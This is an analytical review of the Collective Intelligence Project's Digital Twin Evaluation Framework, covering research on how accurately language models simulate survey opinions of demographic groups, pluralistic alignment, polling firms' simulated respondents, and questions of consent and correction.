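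Global Dialogues could help show which groups models predict well and badly. CIP asks people in every region the same questions, so a difference in a model's error between Latin America and Africa couldn't come from the choice of questions. The comparison would need enough participants in each region.

### Possible causes

There are four common explanations for why models predict some groups worse than others: models vary their answers too little, they stereotype, their training data contains too little text from some groups, or the survey samples are too small to judge their accuracy. Only the first has much direct evidence.

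Hu and colleagues trace part of the lack of variation to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They compared 13 models before and after this training and sorted the questions by how divided people were. They measured division with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally popular. On questions with broad agreement, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more and disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, above which the tuned models predicted worse than the raw ones.

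A segment can have an entropy above 0.8 even when half its members agree on one answer, as in the 50/30/15/5 split, which has an entropy of 0.82. Instruction tuning may therefore help little or do harm on many ordinary survey questions. If the explanation is right, a segment is hard to predict when its members disagree with each other, whoever they are. Hu and colleagues asked the assistants for percentages but read the raw models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, so some of the difference between the two kinds of model could come from the method.

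Real use of AI delegates shows a related problem. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write opinions for their users and look for a consensus. When agents relied on what they remembered about their users, their opinions on a topic were more alike (0.745 on a scale of similarity in meaning) than when they first interviewed users about that topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong. Still, the result suggests that a few answers close to the question help a model more than a long description does, which would support CIP's choice to put related past answers in the prompt.

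Models may predict some groups badly because the training data contains little text from them, but this explanation is largely untested, though plausible. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen more text from educated people and moderates, but they present this as a guess. Testing it would require an estimate of how much each group contributes to the training data, and AI companies rarely publish enough detail to make one.

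Stereotyping would be much easier to test. Peng and colleagues list it as one of five distortions, separate from the failure to tell individuals apart, in the later version of their paper, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces. For groups, the test could compare the predicted gap between two segments with the real one. Suppose 60% of a country's urban residents and 50% of its rural residents support a policy. A model that predicts 75% and 35% gets the direction right but makes the gap four times too large. A model that predicts 55% for both misses the gap entirely, yet its error is only 5 points per group, compared with 15 for the first model. The DTEF collects all the data needed for this calculation, and publishing the gaps alongside the errors would show whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups or misses them.

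Hu and colleagues tested one trait at a time because combining traits leaves too few people in each group, which increases sampling noise. They did this even though their sources include surveys as large as Afrobarometer, whose ninth round had 53,444 participants, according to Hadfield's paper on the Global Representativeness Index. CIP's example of young urban American women combines four traits in a survey about one fiftieth of that size. Even with large surveys, the choice of questions may have introduced noise. Where groups' recorded answers differ most, chance has probably exaggerated some of the differences, and a model can't predict the part that is due to chance.

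### Newer models

Most of these results by group come from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Newer models may predict better, since SimBench scores rose with model size and, among eight models, had a 0.94 correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Extended reasoning did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 39.5 with it and 40.8 without it. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 for their individual twins, but GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall.

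*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) tests six models, including newer generations, but it doesn't rank groups by error because it was designed to measure how much human data twins can save. Better models won't necessarily predict different groups more equally well. In SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score but lost 3.1 points when it predicted specific groups, while DeepSeek-V3, a weaker predictor overall, lost only 1.3.

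## What the test means for pluralistic alignment and opinion research

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with different values, instead of fitting those systems to a single average. CIP presents the DTEF as a benchmark of representativeness, but researchers use "pluralistic" for several abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

### Three kinds of pluralism

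*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is given, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

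Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralistic model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe the main positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or leave things as they are. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, would answer according to that priority. If residents split 50/30/20 over the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would give each position as its answer in the same proportions.

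The DTEF comes closest to measuring distributional pluralism, because it compares a model's percentages with a group's real answers. But Sorensen and colleagues' definition requires the model's own answers to vary as the population's do, whereas CIP asks the model to report how the population divides. A chatbot could report 50/30/20 correctly and still recommend car-free streets to everyone who asks. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating sampled answers and self-reported percentages as interchangeable. A high DTEF score would show that a model can describe a group's opinions, but it would be weak evidence of how the model answers the group's members.

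The test also touches on steerability, since the prompt names a group and the model should adjust to it. Adjusting is not enough, however, because a model can react strongly to a label by falling back on a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring whether the description helps:

$$G = \mathrm{TVD}(Q_0, P) - \mathrm{TVD}(Q_g, P)$$

Here $P$ is the group's real distribution, $Q_0$ is the model's prediction without a description of the group, and $Q_g$ is its prediction with one. Other measures of distance would also work. A positive $G$ means that the description brought the prediction closer to the group's real distribution. Suppose that in the invented chatbot example, the model's prediction without the description had matched the whole sample's answers, which were 0.05 from the segment's. With the description, the prediction was 0.10 away, so $G$ would be −0.05, meaning that the description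 changed the prediction but made it less accurate.

The DTEF does not test Overton pluralism, although CIP has much of the data such a test would need. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the range of reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies and polling people on which are reasonable. Participants in Global Dialogues already write open replies and vote on each other's. In their survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible works on Overton pluralism, none of which examined countries or subgroups separately, so such a test would be fairly new.

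### Predicting, respecting and representing

Suppose 70% of a country's rural residents oppose a law phasing out gas-powered cars, and a model predicts that figure correctly. A rural woman who supports the law because her son has asthma asks the model to help her write to her representative about it. The model would serve her badly if it treated her as an opponent of the law or kept adding the majority's objections to her letter. To respect her view, a model has to find out what it is, which it could do by asking her even if it couldn't predict rural opinion.

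Now suppose the legislature lets an AI agent negotiate for rural residents. The agent can't tell from the 70% figure whether the residents would accept the law in return for cheaper electric cars, or how much weight to give the 30% who disagree. The residents also haven't authorized it to agree to anything. Low and colleagues point to a stricter standard, which Jarrett and colleagues formalized in 2025. Under this standard, an agent represents someone if it reaches the same collective outcome the person would have reached. To test that, researchers would have to run the same negotiation with people and with agents and compare the results.

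In its essay on AI agents, the Collective Intelligence Project separates a person's preferences from their goals and values. Poll answers mostly capture preferences. The organization also wants agents to know when to act alone and when to go back to the person for clarification. It is less careful in the launch post, where it promises users benchmarks for trusting that a model is "a reliable proxy for your interests". A test of groups gives an individual user very little reason for such trust.

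### The case for checking simulated respondents

CIP's main argument is that organizations already use general-purpose models to simulate populations, so someone should test how accurate those models are. The premise is sound, since the polling company Ipsos markets simulated respondents in *Meet Your New Respondents*, and Verasight reports that Gallup has begun researching the technology. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities* that Simile, which sells simulated panels, raised $100 million in February 2026. Simulation is attractive partly because real surveys are getting harder to run. According to Verasight, only about 0.5–2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

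This argument holds even if simulation is a bad idea, because a failing score would be at least as useful as a passing one. It also supports using an outside tester. Ipsos is building a database of real answers with a Stanford University lab to validate its digital twins, but it has a commercial interest in the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project also claims, more ambitiously, that verified models could allow "scalable deliberation", in which institutions use them to explore complex policies and find points of consensus without inventing public support. That requires more than the DTEF measures. Finding a compromise depends on how people's answers to different questions correlate, which the test doesn't score, and people may change their minds when they deliberate. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to test whether models can predict how a segment's poll choices shift after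 a deliberation, but the launch post describes no such task.

### Questions nobody has asked yet

A survey is most valuable when nobody knows the answer, but then researchers can't check a model's prediction. CIP can vouch for a model's prediction on a new question only if accuracy on old questions carries over. Four experiments that Verasight published in June 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

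| Experiment | Simulated respondents | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short descriptions of 1,500 real respondents, given to GPT-4o-mini | Donald Trump's job approval, vote for Congress, housing zoning | About 4 points off on approval, but the wrong side led on zoning, and errors reached 30 points in small subgroups |
| 2 | Added voting history, a view on tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and GPT-5 | Included approval, vote for Congress and immigration | Better on the vote, worse on approval, still far off on immigration |
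| 3 | 2,000 respondents, simulated with GPT-5.2 | 52 questions on six subjects, including health care and technology | Average error of 14.5 points per answer option |
| 4 | 1,000 profiles from census data, with political views estimated from about 15,000 interviews, given to GPT-5.4 | 16 questions, nearly all political | Average error of 6.6 points |

The fourth experiment was an attempt to build the strongest version of the method. That version came within 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 on the vote for Congress, about as close as a repeat poll of 1,000 people would. It missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. It also missed by 10.1 points on whether people would consider a third-party candidate, a question that wasn't about recent news. Verasight concludes that the method works where party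 loyalty largely determines the answer.

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Most of the error is therefore bias, which every additional simulated person shares. Giving the simulated people a briefing on current news made the estimates worse on most questions, because their answers all moved toward the national picture in the briefing.

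Verasight sells surveys, so it benefits from concluding that simulated samples are "predictions, not measurements", but it reports the method's successes prominently and publishes its prompts. A better reason for caution is that the results partly reflect how Verasight designed the test. The company attributes about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to estimating each profile's political views. The DTEF skips this step because it gives the model a real group's recorded traits and answers, so it could well produce smaller errors. CIP hasn't published the scores that would show whether it does.

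Other researchers report better results when models have plenty of real data. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German panel and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best twins were 78.8% accurate, and the highest correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.590, against 0.197 in Peng and colleagues' study. But the panel supplied more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone, and the test questions came from the same survey, which covers topics such as employment and household equipment. These are probably easier to infer than an opinion on a new issue.

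In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used language models to supplement a survey rather than replace it. In an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programs. Models trained on some of these choices predicted others. A random sample of participants combined with the models' predictions gave a better estimate of everyone's preferences than the sample alone. This supports surveying fewer people, as long as the survey still covers the subject at hand.

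The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) can best address the problem of new questions by continuing to collect data. Global Dialogues still produces new answers, and the DTEF can also use any other survey. CIP also planned to identify the question types and conditions for which models are most accurate. That information would be more useful than a leaderboard to an organization deciding whether to trust a simulation.

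### Disagreement within groups

Simulated groups can also disagree less than real ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on a panel of Dutch households in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*. They gave models people's background details and, in most versions, information from their answers before 2023. The models then had to predict those people's later answers. The researchers ran two tasks with 500 people each, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

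On the panel's regular surveys, the distance between simulated and real response distributions fell from 0.530 for a model given no information about the respondents to 0.301 for the best version, where 0 is a perfect match. The share of individual answers that models got exactly right rose much less, from 47.8% to 53.6%. Models did best on questions where people mostly agreed, and worst where answers varied widely or a respondent's pattern of answers was rare.

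Jia and colleagues also grouped real people into clusters by the similarity of their answers, and did the same for the simulated respondents. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance, most versions of the simulation scored close to 0 and the best scored 0.133. A government would learn almost nothing from such a simulation about which camps its population falls into.

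Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was about even across gender, age and household stage, but they did not make the same comparison for religious or political groups. The result is encouraging but limited, because age and gender were the two easiest traits in Hu and colleagues' benchmark.

CIP addresses the loss of disagreement by scoring the whole response distribution, so a model can't do well by guessing the majority view. This helps, but a model can still score well while missing a minority view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a subgroup splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, yet the prediction leaves out an answer that 10% of the subgroup chose. CIP could catch this by also reporting how often a model gives 0% to an answer that people chose.

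In Verasight's fourth experiment, models made the opposite mistake for political parties. They put too much disagreement within each party and too little between the parties, pulling both toward an even split. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The national error was about half as large because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. Wu and Bodhwani give an extreme example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favor a proposal. A model that swaps the groups gets the overall result exactly right but is 60 points wrong about each group. It would pass a check against national results but fail the DTEF, because CIP scores every segment separately. This is one of the strongest arguments for the test.

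### Consent and correction

Survey respondents know they are being asked for their views, and they can refuse. Low and colleagues point out that people simulated by a model cannot see, approve or correct what it attributes to them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), an article about the DTEF, adds that a policy's legitimacy often comes from giving a voice to those it affects, which even a perfectly accurate model cannot do. Accuracy may even make matters worse by making it easier to justify not asking people. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) argue that twins need governance even if they have no power to act for people, because institutions can use them to classify how people think.

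Every answer in an ordinary poll comes from a person who chose to give it, even though polls also draw conclusions about millions of people who were never asked. Respondents can surprise the pollster in ways that no model trained on older opinions would. eWEEK wants communities to be able to contest and correct how models portray them, and it would bar simulated publics from replacing legally required consultations.

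The Collective Intelligence Project wants agents to remain "extensions of human will, not replacements for it", and in its year-end review it calls for "democratic, fiduciary rules", which would oblige an agent to act in the interest of the people it represents. But it doesn't explain in either text how a demographic group could refuse or correct a twin.

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a platform that lets people correct the AI agent that speaks for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join debates unprompted, write opinions, propose consensus statements and rank those of other agents. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them.

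Opinions written from memory were more similar (0.745) than those written after an interview (0.649). This probably isn't specific to one model, because agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Most likely, agents fill gaps in their memory with the opinions a model produces by default on the topic.

This doesn't show that any particular opinion misrepresented its user. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithfulness, and an agent could write highly distinctive opinions that all misrepresent its users. A direct test would be to show users two opinions on the same topic, one of each kind, and ask which is closer to what they think.

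Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A correction can improve the agent's later opinions, but its earlier opinions in other debates stay the same until the user finds and edits each one, so users have more to check as their agents do more for them.

### CIP's plans and the framework's uptake

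In its year-end review for 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project said it would put the DTEF into operation across regions in 2026, build it into Weval's regular testing and make "representational integrity" a standard part of model evaluation. By 2027 it wants several governments and AI companies to use Global Dialogues and Weval when deciding whether to release or buy a model. This ambition has some basis, since the organization reports that Weval's other evaluations influenced how companies adjusted their models in 2025 and provided independent assessments to the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka.

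There is much less public record of the DTEF itself. eWEEK covered it within weeks of the launch, the World Association for Public Opinion Research announced Hadfield's webinar for February 2026, and Low and colleagues cited it that May as an example of research on evaluating digital twins. These are signs of interest among researchers and the trade press, but they don't show that any company or government has used a DTEF score to choose, change or reject a model.
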